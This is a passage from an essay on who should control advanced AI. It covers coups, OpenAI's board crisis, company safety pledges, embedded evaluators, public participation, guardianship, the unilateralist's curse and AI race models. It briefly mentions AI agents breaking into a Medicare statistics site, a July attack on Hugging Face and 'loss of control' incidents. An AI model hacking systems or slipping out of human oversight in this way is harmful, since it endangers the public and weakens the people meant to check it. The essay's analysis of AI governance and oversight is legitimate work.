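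Bullock and colleagues describe free institutions as a fragile balance that depends partly on technology. They cite research suggesting that industrial employment helped democracy because factory workers could organise more easily and rulers had a lot to lose by suppressing them. If AI did most of that work, people would lose some of this bargaining power even if nobody was planning a coup.

The corridor is a metaphor and provides no way to measure how close a government is to either edge. But it shows why a remedy for one danger can worsen the other. Sharing powerful AI widely would make it harder for one ruler to dominate, but it could also arm groups that no state could restrain. Bullock and colleagues accept that public safety may require limits on access to some capabilities. They would combine such limits with privacy-protecting technology, human oversight of automated government and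 new ways for citizens to take part. Davidson and colleagues' proposal to share systems with several parties also falls between a monopoly and release to everyone.

### Courts, states, rivals and slow adoption

Several existing checks, including the courts, make a sudden seizure of power less likely. Courts can declare an order unlawful, but judges rely on officials and police to carry out their rulings, and AI might replace those officials and police. To preserve the courts' power, developers would have to build AI systems that refuse unlawful orders, even from the most senior leaders.

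A federal system gives some officials power that doesn't depend on the national government. American states run elections and have their own police and prosecutors. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested those claims yet, but the suit shows that a company can face a sanction even if the national government is reluctant to act. States have less protection against force, because a president can take command of their National Guard units.

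Rival companies could also resist a plotter who controlled only one developer's AI, provided that their own systems were nearly as good. But one developer's lead could grow quickly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that progress had sped up sharply since about the summer because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. Rivals also offer little protection against a head of state who can pressure all of them at once. The number of AGI projects is therefore only one of the factors that determine how concentrated power becomes.

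Slow adoption seems the best reason to doubt that a coup of this kind is close. Organisations often take years to use what a new technology makes possible. Bullock and colleagues describe a government system that correctly identified fraudulent firms, but the tax department responded late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for following up. An army would probably take even longer to hand command of its weapons to AI. This delay gives legislatures time to act, but it offers less protection against a developer, which has the newest systems first. Hacking also doesn't require the victim to have adopted AI, as Hugging Face discovered in July.

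### OpenAI's board and its chief executive

Until 2025 OpenAI had an unusual structure in which a nonprofit board controlled the business and had a duty to put a public mission ahead of investors. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it but giving few details. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave, many for Microsoft, the company's main investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

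OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but couldn't make the dismissal last. It also had trouble getting information. Helen Toner, a director who left, later said that the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal concluded in 2024 that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, though OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. The board may have judged him wrongly, and the staff had mixed motives, since many expected to sell shares in a deal that the crisis threatened.

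The employees had the same power to refuse that had defeated Kapp, but they used it to defend the chief executive against the people meant to supervise him. As AI does more of a company's research, its employees will lose some of this leverage, whether they want to protect their leaders or restrain them.

Staff can also tell outsiders what is happening, if their contracts let them. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports Altman's statement that in May 2024 OpenAI removed clauses that required silence and let it revoke stock options already granted. Employees who could lose valuable stock options by speaking had a strong reason to keep quiet, so the clauses reduced the chance of detection, which is part of the deterrence condition.

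In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. OpenAI's nonprofit received about a quarter of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. At first nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the directors were largely supervising themselves. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, had examined the plan and obtained commitments, including one that directors would put the mission ahead of shareholders' profits on safety matters. The attorneys general's power doesn't depend on the approval of OpenAI's staff, which makes it harder for the company to ignore.

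### Promises a company writes for itself

Frontier developers also publish safety policies, in which they name dangerous capabilities and the precautions they will take if a model acquires them. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes these policies as conditional red lines that companies set for themselves. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023.

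Anthropic's policy arranged precautions in levels, and the company promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the policy by then gave broad capability thresholds for level 4 but lacked the detailed "warning sign evaluations" the company had promised. Anthropic replied that it had replaced the original approach in an October 2024 revision. The revision's main list of changes didn't highlight the dropped promise, although a marked-up document linked from the same page discussed it.

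A bigger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A serious argument for this change is that if one careful company stops and the others don't, the least careful ones may end up with the most capable systems, and the careful company will have lost its influence over them.

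But competition was the main reason for making such a promise, since a company with no rivals would feel little pressure to cut corners. Like the 14-day limit on embryo research, the pledge was easy to keep until it began to restrict anyone. Parliament would have to vote in public to change the 14-day limit, whereas Anthropic could change its policy by itself. Written policies still help outsiders. Because Anthropic had published the earlier version, they could see that it had weakened the pledge, but they had no way to hold the company to it.

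### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

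The companies soon had to decide how much the evaluators could publish. Two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets, some of which might also be evidence of danger. Anthropic disputed that this described all its talks, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over full reports.

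Ten days later Anthropic announced terms that gave METR, one of the organisations that had investigated the Hugging Face attack, much more freedom. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture remained off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels still need the company's approval to publish.

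Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. The comparison overstates the strength of METR's position in some ways and understates it in others.

| | American bank examiners | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | A government regulator | Anthropic |
| Who sets the main standards | Legislators and regulators | Mostly Anthropic |
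| Can they publish what they find? | Mostly not | Yes, apart from redactions |
| Can they force a change? | Yes, through the regulator's legal powers | No |

METR can therefore make detection more likely, but the sanction has to come from somebody who reads its reports. If METR finds that Anthropic has followed its policy, readers still have to ask whether the policy sets the right limits.

The power to choose an evaluator can also influence what the evaluator writes, since even an honest evaluator may soften its wording to be invited back. METR and Redwood Research told Reuters that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, their report on the Hugging Face attack left out nothing important to their conclusions. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted and edited the report.

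Payment creates a similar problem. METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic does pay its first embedded evaluator, part of the consultancy Accenture. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) notes that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

An experiment in India supports that view. In "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors" (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied audits of 473 factories in Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid its own pollution auditor, and auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. The researchers assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and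 the factories they inspected polluted less. Dangerous tendencies in AI models are much harder to measure than factory pollution, and few organisations have the expertise to look for them, so there isn't yet a large pool of interchangeable AI auditors. But neither difficulty is a reason to let AI companies choose their own auditors.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working at OpenAI for four months. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Altman had promised employee-level access, but nobody outside OpenAI could compel the company to provide it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fall short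 of that promise.

In *Send them in*, Leicht proposes that outside organisations should work permanently inside AI companies on the government's behalf. He argues that many serious risks come from decisions about how to train a model, made long before its release. A government mandate would let the evaluators report to someone who could impose a sanction. It would also give the government a detailed view of the most powerful systems, which is welcome only if the government is accountable too.

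### What speaks for company control

The people who build a system usually know most about how it might fail. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the July attack but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of records only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI caused part of the delay, but any outsider needs time to learn what to ask for. A regulator with too few specialists could easily ban something harmless or approve something dangerous. Companies' expertise is therefore a good reason to let them run tests and design safeguards, but not to let them decide how much risk other people should bear.

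Competition can also improve a company's behaviour. Amodei (2026) calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Other developers did publish safety policies within months of Anthropic's first one. Mowshowitz objects, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a faster race to build superhuman AI. Both effects seem real, but the February rewrite suggests that the pressure to race is stronger when a promise becomes hard to keep. Amodei himself now wants legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators.

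Independence from the state matters most if the government is the likely abuser. When a president commands the army and also controls the only advanced AI, fewer people are left who can refuse an order. A private company can be one of those still able to refuse. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an attacker's iPhone. Apple refused and challenged the order in court, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way into the phone. OpenAI, by contrast, let the White House approve customers for GPT-5.6 in June 2026, though the request had no settled legal basis. A company's freedom to refuse does little to check the government unless the company is willing to use it and a court can protect it.

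## Why the losing side should accept a decision

In 1990, British MPs refused to ban research on human embryos. Most people who regarded that research as killing kept campaigning within the law. Some may have feared prosecution, and others may have hoped to win a later vote. Neither motive required them to believe that Parliament had the right to decide.

If Parliament did have that right, its opponents had a reason to accept the result even though they thought it was wrong. Whether they believed Parliament had the right is a separate question. Similarly, a court can lose public support by ruling correctly in an unpopular case.

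### Participation, fair procedure and good results

Participation alone doesn't make a decision legitimate. Millions may vote in a dictator's plebiscite, but the dictator picks the question and can ignore the answer. A fair procedure isn't enough either. A coin toss treats both sides equally, yet few people would want a country to decide its policy on embryo research that way. The American philosopher David Estlund argued in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that democracy gets its authority partly from making better decisions than chance would.

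Estlund also denied that good judgement gives anyone the right to rule. His reply to an expert who claims that right is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The same reply applies to a company that claims it because the company knows its own models best.

Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, gave results a bigger role. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people would do better at acting on the reasons that already apply to them by following its orders than by judging for themselves. An unelected expert regulator could pass this test. But the test is hard to apply when people disagree about what counts as doing better, as they do about how much danger to accept from a useful technology.

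An essay on the site New Global Politics points out that widely shared benefits are not the same as a fair, free and equal procedure. A company could offer the whole world free medical advice and still give its users no say in what it builds next.

### What people at risk are owed

A common argument for democratic control of AI is that people exposed to a risk should have a say in it. The philosopher Annette Zimmermann, in re:publica's *How to Fight the Broligarchy by Democratizing AI*, points out that a small group of mostly American companies holds the power over AI, while people everywhere bear the risks. She thinks the companies therefore have too little democratic legitimacy.

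Being affected by a decision doesn't always give someone a right to take part in it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her choice will change all their lives, but they don't get to vote on it. The suitors had no claim to marry her, but people do have a claim not to have their medical system hacked. The argument for giving affected people a say is therefore strongest for AI systems that can harm people who never chose to use them.

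AI's effects also extend beyond the borders of any existing democracy. Australians could not vote for the American officials who might have regulated OpenAI's agents before one of those agents broke into the Medicare statistics site. A national vote on AI would give some of the people at risk a say but exclude most of the others.

Pettit argues that power over others is domination, and objectionable, if its holder can use it at will, even if nobody gets hurt. In *On the People's Terms* (2012) he suggested testing whether the losing side could reasonably regard their defeat as tough luck. Perhaps they could if a parliament heard their case before permitting a model they wanted banned, and they could still go to court or campaign for repeal. If one chief executive makes the same decision, they have to live with that person's will. Unhappy customers can leave a company, as its defenders may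 point out, but leaving doesn't remove their risk of a cyberattack.

Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that when citizens disagree and everyone has an equal say in the decision, the losers have a duty to comply. If they refuse, they are treating their own judgement as superior to that of their fellow citizens. He accepts that this duty has limits. A majority can't use its votes to take away other people's basic rights, and a minority that loses on almost everything has less reason to think others are treating it as an equal.

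### When there is no next vote

Losers may also accept defeat out of self-interest. The political scientist Adam Przeworski argued in *Democracy and the Market* (1991) that they comply when their chance of winning later is worth more than what they could get by fighting now.

Suppose the losing side has a 40% chance of winning the next vote, and winning is worth 10 to it. Waiting is then worth 0.4 × 10, or 4. A fight would succeed half the time but do the losers 3 units of harm either way, so it is worth (0.5 × 10) − 3, or 2, and they do better by waiting. But if nobody can reverse the decision once it takes effect, waiting is worth nothing and they do better by fighting.

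Opponents of embryo research could hope that a later Parliament would change the law. People who think that AGI would permanently take control away from humans can't expect another vote after someone builds it. This is a reason to require more than a bare majority for irreversible steps. Supporters of AGI would object that delay is also irreversible for patients who die before AI finds a cure.

### Whether democracies should permit AGI

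In *AGI and Democracy* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal ask whether democracies should allow companies to try to build AGI. Most debate about AI policy assumes that companies will try and focuses on what safeguards they need. Lazar and Pascal argue that a few people at a few companies can't rightfully make a choice that would transform everyone's life, and that the public should first decide whether it wants AGI at all. They cite human cloning as a technology that societies chose to hold back.

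Even if the public agreed to building AGI, Lazar and Pascal would want the public to control how companies built it. A company that invites "inputs" from the public still decides which questions to ask and where the answers count. It will also face many choices where profit conflicts with the public interest, such as how to gather training data, and tens of billions of dollars of investment will push it towards profit. Lazar and Pascal therefore want a well-funded public developer alongside the private ones.

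They also think that AGI could end democracy without disobeying anyone. If it governed better than people do, schools, employers and public agencies would have a strong incentive to let it write and enforce their rules. Next they might let it choose which problems to work on, and eventually set society's priorities. Designing AGI to be controllable wouldn't prevent this, because people who supervise automated systems often fail to use the controls they have.

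Sean Donahue, in *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy*, grants that the usual objections to rule by the most competent may not apply to AI. He argues that even if an AI government made better decisions, people under it would lose the opportunity to achieve something moral together. A country that abolishes slavery after a long argument can claim credit for it, but not if a machine made the decision. The strength of this objection depends on how bad the people's own decisions would have been, since the slaves would have preferred to be free sooner.

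A harder objection to Lazar and Pascal is that democracies don't normally require a vote before people invent things. They leave research lawful until a legislature restricts it, and voters in 1970 could hardly have judged the internet. But a legislature that never considered AGI hasn't approved it merely by leaving it lawful, and one that waits to see its effects faces Collingridge's dilemma, because a technology is hard to control by the time its effects are clear.

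Voters would also need to know what they were voting on. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) shows that definitions of AGI already contain judgements about what matters. OpenAI's charter, for instance, defines AGI by performance at "economically valuable work", which treats other work as less important. So there is no neutral technical definition to put on a ballot. Lazar and Pascal's argument seems to be a better case for laws about particular capabilities, which a legislature could revise, than for a single vote for or against AGI.

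### Objections to more participation

Some people who value democracy don't want the public more involved in decisions about AI. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, makes five objections to broader and deeper participation. He argues that it doesn't answer any real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, and creates moral blind spots of its own. He also argues that it takes a lot of resources, which leads to injustices, and that it is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that lead people to call for it. He would instead make the agencies and executives that already take public decisions more democratic.

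The objection that public participation duplicates regulators' work is strong where a capable regulator exists. A medicines agency that answers to ministers and courts would gain little from a public vote on every AI tool for reading X-rays. The objection is weaker for frontier models in the United States, where no settled federal framework governs releases, so participation would duplicate little. The cost objection is strongest against open meetings, which favour people with free time. Paying people chosen by lot to take part reduces that unfairness but not the expense.

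In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) answer eight sceptical arguments that they think seem plausible but rest on misconceptions. The two sides may disagree less than their titles suggest, since Himmelreich concludes that the question is mainly how to democratise AI, and less whether to.

Another danger is that majorities will use votes to control people who aren't hurting them. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim and votes on every new building. The Muslims would probably never get a mosque. He sees the same impulse in some campaigns against data centres, where opponents claim that nobody wants AI, although about a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots daily. He thinks that if half the population hates a product and a quarter likes it, the quarter should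 still be able to have it.

Masley does want democratic control over AI that concentrates power or makes dangerous weapons easy to get, so his distinction depends on whether a use of AI harms other people, which people also dispute. He thinks data centres burden their neighbours no more than other industry does, but many of those neighbours disagree. Constitutional rights can protect a minority from some majority decisions, but someone still has to decide which harms count.

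### Lafont's objection to blind deference

A mini-public seems to avoid some of these problems because its members study the question and hear from minorities. But Cristina Lafont, a political philosopher, argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that if such a body had the power to decide, all other citizens would be expected to obey people whom they didn't choose and can't remove, and whose reasoning they haven't followed. She calls this blind deference.

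Her objection becomes more serious the better the discussion works. At the Texas event in 2019, many Republicans stopped supporting a policy of making undocumented immigrants leave before they could apply for legal status. A Republican who stayed home and still supported the policy could no longer say that the Republicans in the room spoke for people like him. They might have learned something that would change his mind too, but he would have no way of knowing.

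A defender of mini-publics could reply that citizens already obey laws whose details they have never studied. Lafont can answer that citizens can vote out the legislators who wrote those laws, whereas a mini-public disbands after its decision. She would use mini-publics to inform public debate and challenge majority opinion. In Oregon, panels of about two dozen citizens have studied ballot measures and written a page for the official voters' guide before the public voted. Nobody had to defer to the panel, but a country couldn't hold a referendum on every new AI model.

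Lafont's objection concerns whether citizens ought to defer to a mini-public. Whether they are willing to is something researchers can test.

### How losers react in experiments

The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed people in Chicago for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) and concluded that they comply with authorities largely because they think those authorities act fairly. But people may call a process fair because it gave them what they wanted.

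Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, tried to separate the two in 28 experiments in Sweden. In most of them, people read about a local decision, such as a ban on religious symbols in schools, and the researchers varied who made it and whether it matched what each person had said they wanted. In others, they gave high-school classes an average of about $290 to donate to charity or spend on a celebration, and varied how the class decided.

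Across the 27 main comparisons, getting the preferred outcome affected acceptance about twice as strongly as the procedure did. The gap was far larger in the final experiment, which asked a random sample of 1,001 Swedish adults about banning begging in their municipality. On a scale from 0 to 1, getting the preferred outcome raised acceptance by 0.416. Holding a referendum instead of leaving the decision to local politicians raised it by 0.024, a difference that could be due to chance.

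The referendum made the process seem fairer to people by 0.123 points, but getting the outcome they wanted did so by 0.258, so they were judging the procedure partly by whether they had won. Arnesen's *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* reports two survey experiments in which people also found a decision much more acceptable when it went their way.

Nearly all the procedures that Esaiasson and colleagues compared were ones a democracy might reasonably use, so these results don't show that people would accept control by a single company or ruler just as readily. In one experiment, the researchers made some classes vote again to help the losing option. Acceptance was 0.135 lower in those classes than in classes where the researchers stayed neutral, one of the largest effects of procedure in the series. People may care little which decent procedure their government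 chooses but object strongly when someone rigs it.

Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, studied only people on the losing side. They asked 1,309 Irish adults whether the state should pay everyone a basic income of €200 a week. Each person then read about an imaginary decision, made by parliament or by referendum, that went against their answer. A mini-public had either played no part, recommended what the person wanted, or recommended the decision that was made.

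The averages below, on scales from 0 to 10, follow from the effects that Germann and colleagues reported.

| Who decided against the respondent | Fairness of the process | Willingness to accept the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament, with no mini-public | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Parliament, overruling a mini-public | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Parliament, following a mini-public | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Referendum, with no mini-public | 6.3 | 6.8 |
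| Referendum, overruling a mini-public | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Referendum, following a mini-public | 6.9 | 7.1 |

Losers were more willing to accept parliament's decision when it followed a mini-public's advice, even though the mini-public had also disagreed with them. When the final decision went against that advice, the mini-public's involvement had no clear effect on acceptance. A referendum increased acceptance more than a mini-public did, perhaps because everyone could vote in it. Mini-publics increased acceptance mostly among people who didn't trust politicians, who may be the hardest to reconcile to losing.

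Governments often don't follow the advice of citizens' assemblies. Germann and colleagues note that France rejected 53% of the recommendations of its citizens' convention on climate and modified or watered down another 37%.

The participants only imagined a defeat, on a policy that parliament could later repeal. Encouragingly, people with strong opinions responded to the procedure much as others did, but having a strong opinion about welfare payments is very different from believing that a new AI model could kill your children. Since every participant imagined losing, the experiment also couldn't measure how much more winning would have mattered than the procedure did.

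### Whom the public trusts with AI

Surveys find little confidence in either governments or companies. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults how much confidence they had in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 62% had little or none. About as many, 59%, lacked confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Pew published the results in April 2025, along with a survey of about 1,000 AI experts, more than half of whom also doubted both.

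In the spring of 2025, Pew asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries how much they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. People therefore tended to trust the EU more than the two countries with the most advanced AI companies.

In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) cites a 2026 survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than either the federal government or industry to set limits on AI. He gives neither the question wording nor the sample, so it is hard to know what people meant. Democrats and independents trusted the federal government less, which Rose attributes to Republican control of Washington. He thinks involving the public would rebuild trust, and reports that trust in Taiwan's government rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 as it adopted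 new digital tools and a more open approach. But Taiwan also changed its governing party in 2016 and handled the start of the pandemic well, and either could explain much of the rise.

Even a perfect survey of trust couldn't settle who has the right to decide. Pew asked who would regulate AI effectively, which is a question about competence. A surgeon needs a patient's consent to operate, even if the patient trusts the surgeon completely. Trust also shifts with the party in power, but Congress keeps its right to make laws when one party's supporters stop trusting it. People who say they trust independent experts haven't said who should appoint those experts, or who should decide when they agree on the size of a risk but not on whether to take it.

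## The case for a single controller

Plato compared democracy to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm although none of them has learned to navigate. He thought people with the right knowledge should govern. Modern supporters of putting one authority in charge of advanced AI can also argue for it without assuming wise rulers. If many people can each release a dangerous technology, the most reckless of them decides for everybody. Rivals who fear losing a race neglect safety, and a single authority can act faster than a legislature.

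### Guardianship and Dahl's reply

Guardianship is political theorists' term for rule by a specially qualified few. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture adapted from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, the American political scientist Robert Dahl (1985) tested the idea on nuclear weapons policy, which seemed to suit it best because few decisions are as complex and none could affect more people. He rejected guardianship even there, although he had conceded in 1953 that democratic processes "do not operate effectively" in atomic energy policy, according to Arms Control Wonk (2016).

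Dahl's main reason was that nuclear strategy depends on moral judgements, such as whether it is right to threaten a massacre to prevent one, and what purpose firing back would serve if the Soviet Union had already launched its missiles. Physicists and generals have no special training in such questions, and he suspected that their work might even dull their moral sense.

He also thought technical expertise was narrower than it looked. When the United States decided to put several warheads on each missile, critics relying on common sense warned that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, and arms control became harder. As late as 1982, the American centre that would have warned of an air attack had no reliable emergency power supply.

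Experts have no special skill at weighing risks either. Dahl borrowed a problem from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which a new flu is expected to kill 600 people. One programme would certainly save 200 of them, while the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the first. When researchers describe the same programmes by how many people will die, most choose the second, and experts are just as inconsistent.

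Dahl distinguished guardianship from delegation. Voters who let officials manage nuclear weapons can, in principle, take that authority back. Guardians would hold it permanently, and the people's only remedy would be revolution. He added that no regime had found a reliable way to choose guardians or to remove bad ones.

Dahl's reply is convincing against anyone who claims a permanent right to rule. It is weaker against giving an expert agency the final say on a narrow question, such as whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, because nearly everyone agrees on the goal. It also doesn't show that voters would judge nuclear risks any better. And having only one controller might still be safer, even if that controller is no wiser than anyone else.

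### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, expecting them to do little harm. They multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland. Many others could have introduced rabbits but hadn't. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the case to illustrate how, if each of several people can act alone, the one who most overestimates the benefits decides for all of them, even when everyone means well.

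Suppose N companies each have a model that would do great harm if anyone could download it. Each company has a probability p of wrongly judging the release safe, and they judge independently. Then:

chance that at least one releases it = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten companies each have an independent 10% chance of making a mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. With 20 companies it is 88%. A single controller with the same judgement would have only a 10% chance.

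Other rules do better than a single controller. The table also covers the case where a release would be beneficial and each judge has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing it.

| Who decides | Chance of a harmful release | Chance of blocking a good release |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of ten | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| A single controller | 10% | 10% |
| A majority of ten (at least six) | 0.015% | 0.16% |
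| At least eight of ten | 0.00004% | 7% |
| All ten | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |

Unanimity makes a harmful release almost impossible, but it lets the most pessimistic member block a good one. Bostrom and colleagues treat such vetoes, like those of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, as the same curse in reverse. Requiring eight votes out of ten makes both mistakes less likely than having a single controller does. The curse is therefore an argument for making one decision as a group. Having a single ruler is only one way to do that, and not a very good one. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly rule that the tallest person decides. It would remove the bias towards acting, but leave everyone subject to that person's mistakes.

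The majority's tiny error rate depends on independent judgement, as in the jury theorem. If all ten judges follow the same signal half the time, and that signal is wrong 10% of the time, the majority allows a harmful release about 5% of the time, which is still half the single controller's error rate.

Careful people can reduce the problem without a central decision by acting only when the benefits look large enough even after they allow for their own optimism. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, stresses that the curse doesn't affect people who reason this way. But the people who cause the trouble are the least likely to make this allowance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the curse to superintelligent AI and warns that the least cautious developer could determine the outcome.

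Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise a harder objection, that much progress has come from people who defied their contemporaries. Most officials with access to the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of American policy in Vietnam, would presumably have voted against leaking them, but Daniel Ellsberg leaked them anyway. People may remember such mavericks' successes better than their failures. Still, a rule that stops a reckless release of a model could also stop an employee from exposing a reckless company, so the rule should exempt that kind of disclosure.

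It also matters who gets a vote. If only those able to release the technology could vote, the people who would suffer the consequences would be excluded. So would anyone who had declined to develop it because they thought it too dangerous, which would bias the result towards release. A vote among frontier AI developers would exclude both groups.

### A vulnerable world

Some people don't mean well. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but nobody knew that before doing the physics. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, in which a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

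His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no global authority can reliably solve problems between states, and people's motives vary so widely that a few want mass destruction. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true.

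If one person in a million would destroy a city given the chance, about 8,000 people worldwide would do it. Threats of punishment wouldn't deter them all. Bostrom's first remedy is therefore preventive policing, with enough surveillance to stop an attack while someone is still preparing it. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and AI passes suspicious recordings to human officers. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

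Policing can't stop states from using a dangerous technology. If whoever attacks first can win safely, each state has reason to strike before the others do, even though all would prefer peace. Bostrom's second remedy is therefore global governance strong enough to compel states. He thinks both policing and global governance might have to be in place before a dangerous discovery is made, because the discovery could spread within days, while governments have failed for decades to eliminate the risk of nuclear war.

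In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance. Bostrom also accepts that his remedies could be dangerous. Surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion, and if a harmful ideology captured a world government, people would have no other country in which to show that something else worked better. He doesn't try to weigh these dangers against the benefits.

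Suppose, for illustration, that universal surveillance would cut the chance of devastation from 10% to 1% but add a 15% chance of permanent tyranny. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how bad permanent tyranny is compared with devastation, and nobody knows the real probabilities. The people running the system would also have a reason to exaggerate the danger of devastation. An essay in New Humanist argues that fear of extinction from AI could lead democracies to adopt emergency powers and suspend freedoms.

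Less drastic measures can deal with some of the same dangers. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories wouldn't need their own synthesis machines. For now, training a frontier AI model takes huge data centres, which governments can find much more easily than the glass and batteries for his hypothetical easy bomb. Once people can download a dangerous model, though, controlling it becomes much more like controlling that bomb. These examples support strong public control over a few stages of development, but not surveillance of everyone.

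### Why racing teams may cut safety

Competitors can also create danger without being reckless or malicious. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability c between 0 and μ and then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a weak team can get ahead by cutting safety. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

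A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The enmity e measures how much teams dislike losing to one another. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows any team's ability, including their own. If a team cuts safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s and the team prefers its own success by e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

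s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n)

If this value is more than 1, teams choose complete safety. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by cutting safety further. The following results assume μ = 1.

| Number of teams | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% |

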